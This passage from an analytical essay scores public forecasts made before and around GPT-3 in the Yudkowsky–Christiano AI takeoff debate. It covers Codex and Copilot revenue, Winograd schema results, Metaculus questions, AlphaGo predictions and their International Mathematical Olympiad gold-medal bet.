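A small example supports him. Suppose answering a request costs a company 10 cents in computing, and each new version of its model gives answers worth 2 cents more to customers than the last. The company can't profitably sell versions whose answers are worth 5, 7 or 9 cents, but it can profitably sell the next one, whose answers are worth 11 cents. Revenue can therefore jump from zero while the technology improves at a constant rate.

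Vaniver agreed that OpenAI's revenue from GPT-3 would probably look smooth until something major changed, such as a competitor arriving. He still thought the beginnings and ends of trends were more informative than the smooth parts between them. He suggested that the economic value of horses rose and fell mostly smoothly, but that understanding it requires knowing about domestication, stirrups and the car. He expected language models to learn to find security flaws in 2020 software within thirty years, but could not say when, and thought the change would look in retrospect like "flicking a switch".

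Barnett and Vaniver were mostly answering different questions. Barnett was right that a first sale is weak evidence of a jump in the technology, but as Vaniver pointed out, nobody could have used the perplexity graph to predict when the first sale would come. How revenue changed after that sale is more useful evidence about takeoff.

### The car that handles 99% of road situations

Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is nearly worthless. This comparison gives a reason to expect jumps after the first sale too. If a journey contains 100 situations and failures are independent, the car completes 37% of journeys without help. A car that handles 99.9% of situations completes 90%, so most of the value could come from the last small improvement.

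Yudkowsky also used the car to argue that economies keep out useful technology. In a discussion with him and Christiano on 21 September, Cotra replied that huge gains could come from lightly regulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as manufacturing, shipping and software. People were already starting to use Codex for routine programming. Yudkowsky agreed that a much better Codex could be useful in many parts of the economy. He suspected that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he thought he could easily be wrong.

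In a conversation with Yudkowsky that evening, Carl Shulman made a similar objection. He put the software industry at close to half a trillion dollars and said the internal work of writing software was almost entirely unregulated. Even for cars, he added, regulators had let Tesla sell Autopilot. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had built a fenced city for 99% self-driving cars. He was also disappointed that translation had not taken off by 2021, despite the money to be made. When GPT-2 came out, he had thought it might, because the model seemed to show that a neural network could understand enough to translate well.

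The car comparison suits some uses of a language model better than others. A passenger can't undo a bad turn at a junction, but a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and type the line herself. A model that is right a third of the time may therefore be worth paying for, and its value can rise gradually as it makes fewer mistakes. This is closer to Christiano's view that GPT-3's problem was that it was dumb, not that it was incomplete. Completeness matters more once people give a model a whole job and stop checking each line, as they later began to do with coding agents.

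### Christiano's forecast for Codex

Codex, a programming model that OpenAI developed from GPT-3, was a few weeks old when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed it on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence one day at a surprisingly high base level", and he thought the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano answered that Codex wasn't useful yet either, though he called it a radically better demonstration than anything before it. As in *Takeoff speeds*, he thought people usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a very big deal, and then improve it gradually.

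An hour later he said he expected the value of Codex to be modest compared with its development cost. He thought that value might rise quickly to a starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year.

Yudkowsky gave no figures. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He offered to consider a bet in which Christiano would bet on the forecast and Yudkowsky on every other outcome. Christiano thought the bet would have to be on whether value was above or below some number, because big jumps in value surprised him, but he was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a technology failed to make money. They also discussed betting on whether income would follow a smooth exponential or something "jumpier", but found no way to measure that.

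Yudkowsky said that if he were betting on a sudden rise in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated industry "like Codex or anime waifus", the latter meaning romantic chatbots.

### Scoring the forecast

The table uses $10 million for 2022, when the first big product built on Codex went on sale. Christiano said the starting point would be below that, so the second column is the top of his range.

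| Year | Doubling yearly from $10 million | GitHub Copilot, annual rate | Later products, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 million | on sale from June | – |
| 2023 | $20 million | about $100 million (October) | – |
| 2024 | $40 million | at least $200 million (July) | – |
| 2025 | $80 million | about $270 million (January) | Claude Code and Cursor, over $1 billion each (November) |
| 2026 | $160 million | about $470 million (January) | Claude Code, over $2.5 billion (February) |

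GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. It ran on Codex at first and later on newer models. Microsoft regularly tells investors how many paying subscribers Copilot has but not its revenue, so most of the figures in that column are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of paying subscribers by $100, the lowest yearly price at launch. Businesses paid more, so the true figures are probably higher.

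Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported over a million paying Copilot users in October 2023. In July 2024 he said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports around the time of the purchase put GitHub's annual revenue at $200 million to $300 million. In January 2026 Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers, 75% more than a year earlier.

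Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes, runs and corrects code with much less supervision than Copilot first needed. Its annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing product it is well above what customers paid over the past year. Cursor is a code editor from the start-up Anysphere that uses models from several companies.

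How well Christiano did depends on which products count as Codex.

The forecast was too high on the narrowest reading, which counts only OpenAI's own sales of the model. OpenAI offered Codex to developers as a free trial and withdrew it in March 2023, then reused the name for a different product in 2025. But programmers mostly used Codex through Copilot, so counting only OpenAI's sales leaves out nearly all of the value Christiano was trying to estimate.

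Copilot is the fairest choice, because it began as Codex in a code editor and people have paid for it continuously since 2022. The revenue Christiano predicted was too low by a factor of about five in 2023 and 2024 and about three at the start of 2026. He predicted the growth rate very well. The number of paying subscribers rose from about 1 million to 4.7 million in 27 months, doubling almost exactly every year. If the average subscriber paid about the same throughout, revenue doubled yearly too. His big error was about the start, when Copilot's revenue went from nothing to about $100 million a year within sixteen months of the product going on sale, ten times the highest starting point he had suggested.

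The forecast does much worse when compared with each year's best-selling coding product, whoever made it. Claude Code's $2.5 billion is about 16 times the forecast for 2026. Yearly doubling from $10 million would not have reached that amount until about 2030. From Copilot's $100 million in October 2023 to Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February 2026, the leading product's revenue doubled about every six months. Adding all the products together would make the error larger.

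Starting the forecast in 2021 doubles every figure in it and raises the one for 2026 to $320 million. Copilot exceeded even that, so the forecast was too low with either starting year.

Christiano therefore underestimated how much money AI coding would make, except on the narrowest reading, and he erred in the direction he had said would surprise him. He had offered the numbers off the cuff, as "maybe something like" what he expected, but a factor of 16 is a large miss even for a rough guess. His forecast about development costs was more accurate. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in the same month that Claude Code passed $2.5 billion. The funding pays for much more than coding research, but it suggests that Claude Code's revenue was still modest compared with the company's spending.

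Yudkowsky deserves some credit for naming programming as a place where income might jump, but little for anticipating the size of the rise. He had said that five years of stagnation would not surprise him much either, so his forecast allowed for almost any result.

### What revenue can show about capability

Claude Code's growth looks like less of a jump if the graph includes other coding products than if it starts at Claude Code's release. Copilot had already been on sale for three years, and Cursor reached $1 billion in the same month as Claude Code. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing out of nowhere. Claude Code entered an existing market and reached a fortieth of that amount.

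The timing of releases also affects the shape of a revenue curve. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each step "determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". If a model becomes twice as useful every year, customers see it double with each annual release, but they see an eightfold jump if its maker waits three years. Anthropic's models could already write code before May 2025, so part of Claude Code's growth in its first nine months came from packaging that ability in a form people wanted.

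Revenue can also rise when a product adds no new value. When a programmer cancels one coding tool and subscribes to another, the second company's revenue goes up even if she gets no more work done. Such switching affects a single product's revenue more than the total for all products, which is a reason to prefer the total when asking how useful AI has become.

Competition can also keep revenue from reflecting a product's value. On 14 September, Yudkowsky said that a company's earnings are not the same as the gains from trade. Suppose a tool saves a programmer $1,000 of work a year and sells for $100. The seller's revenue includes only the $100. If a rival then forces the price down to $50 while a better model raises the saving to $2,000, revenue per customer halves even though the tool is twice as useful. Yudkowsky worried that this would make a bet on Codex's income unfair to him, since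 its ability could jump without its income rising. Christiano agreed that the bet might be unfair to Yudkowsky, but his reason was that programmers might take a long time to adopt Codex.

These problems mostly make revenue an unreliable sign that ability has grown smoothly. A large and lasting rise in total revenue is better evidence that AI has become more useful, because customers rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Even then, the rise could come from a better product or a bigger sales force rather than a better model.

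Revenue is also a much stronger test of Christiano's view than of Yudkowsky's. By the end of their conversation, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if someone could do so with a model that ended the world. Christiano said this removed most of the disagreements that were easy to bet on, because money was their only general measure of whether people cared about a technology.

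Forecasters still use revenue to gauge AI progress, with reservations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates how much more computing AI will need before it can fully automate coding. It combines separate estimates based on revenue, time horizons and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. It gives uplift the most weight, partly because the level of uplift that would correspond to full automation is clearer than the level of revenue.

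## What was on record before May 2020

In the comments under his first published chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer to my mainline" than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano needed to have said so beforehand, ideally where other people could see. He credited Dario Amodei, as he did in his conversation with Ngo, and said Amodei had "clearly called it in advance", but did not say where Amodei had made the prediction.

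Checking any of this requires reading what people wrote before OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, the date given in Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022).

### Rules for scoring

A prediction counts only if it is dated before 28 May 2020 and is specific enough for a stranger to check against GPT-3. "Somebody will train a language model with more than 100 billion parameters in 2020" is specific enough, but "AI will keep improving" is not, because almost nothing that could have happened in 2020 would have contradicted it.

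A correct prediction supports one side of the takeoff dispute only if the other side expected something different. Christiano made much the same point when Yudkowsky urged him to go on record. He said he could list plenty of forecasts that were bold compared with the market's, but that he knew how to compare forecasters with each other and mostly did not know what it meant to judge one on an absolute scale.

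The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

### Christiano

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* came out on 24 February 2018, more than three months before the first GPT model, and contains no forecast about language models. GPT-3 fits its claim that slightly worse versions usually come first, since it followed GPT-2 and several models from other companies that were larger than GPT-2, the biggest with 17 billion parameters. But Yudkowsky also expects powerful systems to have forerunners, so this is not evidence for Christiano's view over his.

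Another claim in the essay can't be scored, because GPT-3 could equally well support or contradict it. Christiano wrote that people could probably already build universal AIs, meaning ones that would reach any level of ability given enough time to learn. He thought nobody did so because universality was not important to performance and the systems would be very slow. One could argue that GPT-3 contradicts this, since learning new tasks from a prompt improved its performance, or that such few-shot learning falls far short of universality.

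Christiano's older post, *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), comes closer. He argued that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking. GPT-3 is encouraging evidence for that idea, which was much less popular in 2016 than it is now. But he gave no model size, date or task, and if GPT-3 had failed, that would not have refuted his argument.

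Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he had bet on deep learning by moving into practical machine learning and spending years on it, although he loved theory. He had long expected powerful systems to learn mostly by imitating what people do over short periods, and then from a much smaller amount of feedback on longer tasks. He said this was why language models had interested him.

The published record supports his account of his interest in language models. In September 2019 he co-authored *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* with Ziegler, Stiennon and others, who trained a version of GPT-2 using people's judgements of its writing. He probably would not have done this work if he had thought language models were a dead end. But people work on technologies for many reasons, and the paper contains no forecast of how good the next model would be.

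None of these writings predicts that a larger language model would learn tasks from examples in its prompt. Christiano may well have expected something like GPT-3, but he made no public forecast that shows it.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) happens to touch on one of GPT-3's abilities, two-digit addition. It is a parable about people who do not understand arithmetic and are trying to build a machine that adds. One of their misguided proposals is a machine that understands natural language, so that it can find out what 21 plus 16 is by exploring the web. Thirteen years later, GPT-3 learned two-digit addition from text, most of it from the web.

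Yudkowsky argued in the parable that someone who understands addition doesn't need such a roundabout method. A pocket calculator is still far better at sums than GPT-3, so the parable is not a failed forecast. The post mainly shows how strange the idea of learning arithmetic by reading seemed in 2007.

One disagreement in the 2008 debate with Hanson bears more directly on language models. In the post *I Heart CYC*, Hanson praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so people had to supply knowledge until the systems could learn by reading. Hanson found this reasonable. GPT-3 learned by reading without any hand-entered knowledge, so Lenat's view was clearly wrong on this point, although Hanson had endorsed it rather than proposed it himself.

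Yudkowsky replied that being able to repeat English statements is not knowledge. He suggested replacing all the English labels in a supposed AI with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. He was right to doubt Cyc. GPT-3 does rather well on his test, because it receives each piece of text as an arbitrary number and has to learn from how the numbers occur together. But he did not predict that a system would do well on it by learning to continue text.

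Hanson's later posts fit GPT-3 better than Yudkowsky's account of him suggests. In *Better Babblers* (2017), he wrote that most student essays and much polite conversation require little more than knowing which words tend to go together. If he was right, a machine that learned those patterns could sound like many people without understanding much. This is close to what Yudkowsky later called GPT-3's shallowness.

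In October 2017 Hanson also answered Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, was evidence for a sudden takeoff. Hanson said that computer science had long produced simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists and for linear regression, that beat people at many scattered tasks. He expected more such tools, and doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere near the last one needed for human-level AI.

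GPT-3 can be seen as another general tool with a simple design. It counts much more against the view of knowledge that Hanson endorsed in 2008 than against the position he held in 2017. This may explain why he showed no surprise at GPT-3, as Yudkowsky noticed in 2021, though Yudkowsky did not quote anything Hanson had written about the model.

Yudkowsky's most technical work on takeoff before GPT-3 was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It examines how much additional ability an AI would gain by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself, and uses human evolution and other history to limit the range of answers. In 2021 he complained that Christiano had not argued in this much detail. The paper makes no forecast about language models, and GPT-3 cannot improve itself, so GPT-3 does not test the paper's main claims.

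By 2017, Yudkowsky had written in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained that "reality held a more extreme position than I did on the Yudkowsky-Hanson spectrum". He extended this point in 2021, when he admitted that he had also been wrong about 2015 to 2020, the period that includes GPT-3.

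It was honest to say so, but a forecast is still wrong when events overshoot it. The comparison is also only with Hanson. Christiano agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual, but he also thought simple neural networks might reach human-level AI, so evidence that simple methods work better than Hanson expected does not count against Christiano.

### The fire alarm and the Winograd schemas

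Yudkowsky published *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to react. He argued that AI would have no equivalent, and that no advance would make everyone agree that human-level AI was close.

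The reaction to GPT-3 matched Yudkowsky's prediction of how people would respond. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the GPT-3 paper arrived to "no fanfare and much scoffing". Many readers thought it absurd to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. Yudkowsky's correct prediction is weak evidence about takeoff, since people could ignore the early stages of a gradual takeoff too.

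The essay also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was far away. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, the panel named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The best systems were then getting 50% to 60% of the schemas right.

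A typical Winograd schema is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," followed by the question of what is too big. There are two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

| Time | System | Winograd schemas right |
|---|---|---|
| At the panel | Best systems | 50–60% |
| A few months later | New method | up to 70% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
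| Later in 2019 | Best fine-tuned system | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3–89.7% |

The panellist who chose Winograd schemas was narrowly right. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the schemas had been solved the year after the deadline. GPT-3 came too late to affect the result, and a fine-tuned system had already done slightly better. GPT-3's novelty was doing nearly as well without training on the task. However, Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 schemas in its training text, though in a different format. GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the schemas their check had not flagged.

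Yudkowsky gave no forecast for the schemas. He took the panel's silence as a sign that the experts had no working model of progress, yet were confident about the distant future. One reader objected that silence was a reasonable response to a hard and unfamiliar question, since the researchers had to think of many possible achievements, decide which were nearly impossible, and then pick the least impressive. The reader added that they had little to gain from being right and would look foolish if wrong.

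That objection seems fair about the silence, but the forecasts are still missing. The panel made one checkable claim about language, about a test that already existed.

### The forecasting sites

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to set questions, keeps better records. A commenter on the 2021 chats suggested using it as a rough stand-in for people who reason like Christiano, because its forecasts tended to agree with his view. The commenter found too little evidence to support many conclusions, and it was unclear what would have counted as predicting GPT-3.

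The most useful question was about computing power. In January 2019, Metaculus opened *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), on whether an AI would be trained using that many operations, about 6.02 × 10^23, by the end of the year. Forecasters gave this a 70% chance, and it did not happen. Their Brier score was 0.49, worse than if they had said 50%.

GPT-3 appeared five months after the deadline and used about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the number in the question. These forecasters thought it likely that somebody would do a larger training run in 2019 than OpenAI did for GPT-3. The amount of computing should not have surprised people, whatever else about GPT-3 did.

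On Metaculus, 33 forecasters answered the question *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* They predicted 39.6, and the official result was 50.1. Lower perplexity is better, so they had expected too much progress. The commenter who cited the question blamed the error mostly on how the question had been set up, and pointed readers to a post-mortem by the researcher Daniel Filan.

GPT-2 had reached 35.8 in February 2019, so the official result must have left it out. The forecast was 3.8 points too pessimistic if GPT-2 counts and 10.5 points too optimistic if it does not, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could both cite the question.

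Barnett (2020) asked *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* on 22 February, three months before GPT-3. Such a model would be nearly 6,000 times as large as the largest ordinary language model at the time, which had 17 billion parameters. Metaculus resolved the question as yes in March 2022. The commenter took the question as evidence that forecasters had generally anticipated a large increase in model size.

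The final forecast was 90%, but by then people had seen GPT-3 and its successors, so that figure cannot show what they expected in early 2020. The question also covered a broader class of models than GPT-3's. In 2017, Google researchers had already described a "mixture of experts" language model with 137 billion parameters. A stricter version of the question requires a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every input, and the forecast on that version was only 15%.

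The three questions are about the cost and size of models and a single measure of how well they predict text, not about what a larger model would be able to do.

### Which trend to extend

A forecast of GPT-3's size based on past growth would have depended on which trend the forecaster chose. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, then by another five in only four years. That is about 27% a year before 2018 and about 18-fold a year afterwards.

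GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters. If its successors had grown at the pre-2018 rate, GPT-3 would have had about 190 million in May 2020. But GPT-2 came out eight months after GPT-1 and was 13 times as large. A forecaster who extrapolated from those two models would have predicted about 190 billion parameters for the day OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, only 7% more than GPT-3 had.

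In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If the largest runs had kept doubling at that rate after AlphaGo Zero, the largest by May 2020 would have used nearly 300 times as much as GPT-3.

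GPT-3 was therefore a thousand times larger than one trend implied, almost exactly the size another implied, and far cheaper than a third implied. The match with the second trend is less impressive than it looks, because that trend is a line through two points and is easy to choose once one knows the answer. Yudkowsky complained about this kind of hindsight.

The break in model size after 2018 is also a problem for the claim that people could simply have extended the long-run trend. Christiano's point about measuring results at a fixed level of spending does not explain GPT-3's timing. To predict when a model of that size would arrive, a forecaster needed to know that someone was about to spend much more on language models.

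### OpenAI's bet

OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 can be treated as an implied forecast. Edouard Harris, who had argued that the lack of predictions was significant, mentioned it as a possible exception, because OpenAI had bet that scale would bring a meaningful overall improvement and had been right. He added that one could argue Christiano deserved some credit because he was at OpenAI at the time, though Harris had never seen Christiano make that argument.

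The amount OpenAI spent on training GPT-3 is weaker evidence of its confidence than it seems, because a company can reasonably fund a project it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the training cost at about $5 million. If OpenAI thought a successful model would be worth $50 million, the run made sense at any chance of success above 10%. If it thought success would be worth $500 million, any chance above 1% was enough.

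Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders were fairly confident. In February 2020 Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* on a secret OpenAI project to train a system on images, text and other data with massive computing resources. People familiar with the plan told her that the leadership considered it the most promising way to reach human-level AI. OpenAI had also published scaling laws in January that predicted GPT-3's loss quite well.

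Branwen's essay called OpenAI's strategy a "startup-like bet" that the scaling hypothesis was true. The hypothesis holds that sufficiently large networks will become more intelligent without fundamentally new designs. He contrasted OpenAI with DeepMind, which had more money and staff. He thought DeepMind expected to need the right algorithm for each part of the mind, and would scale up each one only after finding it.

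OpenAI therefore gets credit for correctly predicting that scaling would keep working, while its rivals acted as though they doubted it. The decision to train GPT-3 does not show which abilities the company expected the model to have. It also does not count against Yudkowsky, who had not predicted that scaling would stop working at that size.

Branwen admits in the same essay that he was surprised, because he had expected something closer to 100 billion parameters. Results from several large models in 2019 and early 2020 had suggested to him that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and he thought it might be hard to justify going further by 100 billion parameters. He also says he knows of no one who predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did.

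He wrote this after GPT-3 came out, so it is not an advance prediction. But it is more believable than a claim to have foreseen GPT-3, since people rarely invent memories of having been wrong. It also means that he had not made a successful prediction himself, though he later pressed others hardest for theirs.

### Was few-shot learning predictable?

Barnett had conceded to Branwen that nobody in the 2021 comments could produce a 2018 prediction of few-shot learning. By calling GPT-3 predictable, Barnett meant only that Christiano would not have firmly ruled it out in 2018. This is a much lower standard than having predicted GPT-3, and Yudkowsky would meet it too, because he had not ruled GPT-3 out either.

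In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (February 2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues tested translation between English and French with the same kind of few-shot prompt that Brown and colleagues later used for GPT-3. The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human translations.

| Direction | GPT-2 | GPT-3, few-shot |
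|---|---|---|
| English to French | 5 | 32.6 |
| French to English | 11.5 | 39.2 |

GPT-2 could already do few-shot translation fifteen months before GPT-3, though poorly. Christiano's general argument would lead one to expect this kind of weak early version. However, few people publicly predicted from GPT-2's score of 5 that the next model would translate well, so the result was of little use as a warning.

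The abstract of the GPT-2 paper says that a model's capacity is essential to doing tasks without specific training, and that performance across tasks improves log-linearly as capacity grows. This means each doubling in size adds about the same amount to the score. Radford and colleagues were describing models they had already trained, but anyone could have extended the trend and checked it against GPT-3. Most of GPT-3's abilities did continue to improve with size, though performance on arithmetic rose much more steeply.

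Amodei co-authored both this paper and *AI and Compute*. Together they are a plausible basis for the credit Yudkowsky gave him, although neither specifies what a 175-billion-parameter model would do.

A forum user with no part in the takeoff debate made the most specific forecast. On 21 March 2019, five weeks after GPT-2's release, the user posted guesses about a future GPT-3, and scored them when the GPT-3 paper came out.

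The user correctly guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 and have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The guess of 400 gigabytes of training text was close to the 570 gigabytes of filtered web text that OpenAI reported. The user did not estimate computing power, writing only "No idea." The user also wrongly expected that GPT-3 would train on pictures and generate them, and that the public would not know about it until 2021.

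Branwen thought the mistake about pictures came from being too specific about OpenAI's strategy. He said it would have been better to predict results that OpenAI could reach in several ways, such as news articles as good as a person's or a model with over 100 billion parameters. Even so, the forecast shows that someone outside OpenAI could get GPT-3's size and year right from public information. It lists translation among the expected abilities, but not learning new tasks from a prompt.

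### What people remembered about AlphaGo

Most claims about who was surprised by GPT-3 rest on memory, and a dispute over AlphaGo shows how unreliable memory can be. In the 2021 chats, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and that he hadn't disagreed. He cited this as an example of good forecasters failing.

A commenter found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the forecast on the public site Good Judgment Open was a 65% chance that AlphaGo would win the match. That forecast had been fairly stable since early February. Metaculus was at 64%. Because AlphaGo won, a forecast of 65% has a Brier score of 0.12, whereas one of 20% has a score of 0.64. The forecasts on these two sites were therefore reasonably good, although Yudkowsky remembered a bad failure.

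Yudkowsky replied that anyone could take part on both sites, and that he was remembering what superforecasters in particular had said, such as one whose comment he linked to. He added that he had bet his own money and advised others to bet, so he would be surprised if his memory were that bad. The commenter then checked the spread of Metaculus forecasts and found that a fairly large group had said 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters had given a higher number.

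He remembered correctly that he had lost money, since he had written about it in 2017. The 20% may also have been some superforecasters' estimate. But it was not the general expectation just before the match, and readers of the chat could not have known that without the records.

The records also supported part of Yudkowsky's case. Another Metaculus question was whether an AI would beat a top human Go player during 2016. The median forecast rose from about 30% to 90% after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* (2014) that at the recent rate of improvement, programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years after the book came out.

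People had therefore been surprised, mostly by the announcement in January rather than the match in March. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's strongest successor was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. After going through the ratings again, he settled on about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

The AlphaGo records showed errors in what both Yudkowsky and Christiano had said. Nobody had posed a comparable question about GPT-3's abilities before its release, so there was no similar way to check Yudkowsky's claim that it had caught people flatfooted or Christiano's claim that it was close to what he had expected.

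### The scores

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky made a scorable public forecast of GPT-3's abilities. The most successful statements, from OpenAI's researchers and an anonymous forum user, were not about takeoff. On this evidence, neither side can claim to have predicted GPT-3.

| Statement | Date | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, following Lenat: AI needs hand-entered knowledge before it can learn by reading | 2008 | GPT-3 learned by reading alone | Miss |
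| Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | 2013 | No forecast about language models | None |
| Christiano: large neural networks might lead to human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas | 2016 | Still open in May 2020 | None |
| Panellist: Winograd schemas will not reach 80–90% in two years | By 2017 | Reached the year after the deadline | Narrow hit |
| Yudkowsky, *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*: no advance will make everyone agree that human-level AI is near | October 2017 | Many researchers scoffed at GPT-3 | Hit, about people's reactions |
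| Hanson: more general tools with simple designs will appear | October 2017 | GPT-3 fits the description | Hit, but vague |
| Christiano, *Takeoff speeds*: slightly worse versions usually come first | February 2018 | GPT-2 and models of up to 17 billion parameters came first | Hit, but Yudkowsky also expected forerunners |
| Metaculus: 70% chance of a training run of 6.02 × 10^23 operations in 2019 | Early 2019 | No such run; GPT-3 later used about half as many | Miss |
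| GPT-2 paper: performance across tasks rises steadily with size | February 2019 | Mostly continued; arithmetic rose faster | Mostly a hit |
| Forum user: GPT-3 in 2020, with 100 billion to a trillion parameters, trained on text and pictures | March 2019 | Right about the year and size, wrong about pictures | Mixed |
| Metaculus: best Penn Treebank perplexity of 39.6 | 2019 | 50.1 officially; 35.8 if GPT-2 counts | Miss, in a direction that depends on the rules |
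| Barnett's question about 100 trillion parameters | February 2020 | Yes, in March 2022 | None; the 90% forecast came after GPT-3 |
| OpenAI's decision to pay for GPT-3 | Before May 2020 | Scale kept improving results | Hit on scale, none on particular abilities |
| Branwen's expectation that scaling curves were bending | Reported after GPT-3 | They did not bend | Miss, by his own account |

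## How the forecasts made in 2021 turned out

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a forecast of GPT-3 on record, so in late 2021 they tried to forecast what would come after it. They found one clear bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was more likely than Christiano did, and it happened. Their other predictions were less precise, and most of those that have come true are consistent with both views.

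### Why they struggled to find bets

Yudkowsky expected surprises but didn't know where they would come, and on any single trend he would usually extrapolate, as Christiano would. In a comment under the published chats, he wrote that when people say something definitely couldn't start in 2022, he replies that it wouldn't surprise him if it did. He said this might sound bold, but he was "just expressing" his ignorance.

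The bet they had discussed on a collection of trends could have avoided this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky gives each of 20 trends a 15% chance of breaking upwards within three years, and Christiano gives each 5%. Both would bet against a break in any particular trend, but Yudkowsky expects three breaks and Christiano expects one. If the trends are independent, exactly three breaks would be about four times as likely under Yudkowsky's probabilities as under Christiano's, and exactly one break would be nearly three times as likely under Christiano's.

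Yudkowsky doubted, however, that they would disagree about the odds. He expected that both would first look up how often such trends had broken in the past and would arrive at similar numbers. Each also thought the present world looked just as his own view implied, so each expected the other to offer a bold forecast.

They agreed to discuss where they thought AI was going over the next three years and have someone review the discussion afterwards. Yudkowsky proposed that if one of them endorsed the other's forecast, neither should get credit if it came true. Under that rule, much of what they went on to say cannot count in favour of either of them.

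### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. In November 2021 a reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. He had already said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by AI beating the Olympiad in 2024.

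Christiano first thought 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. His February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives the final numbers.

| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | No |
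| AI wins silver or bronze, but not gold | About 20% | No figure | Silver-level score in 2024, but over the time limit |

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a figure higher than 16%, so that he would lose more credit if he was wrong, but Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated his forecast as a flat 16%. They were to use the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for an AI contest, except for its requirement that the AI be open source, which Yudkowsky refused to accept. The AI had to be built before the Olympiad. A silver or bronze medal would not count in Yudkowsky's favor.

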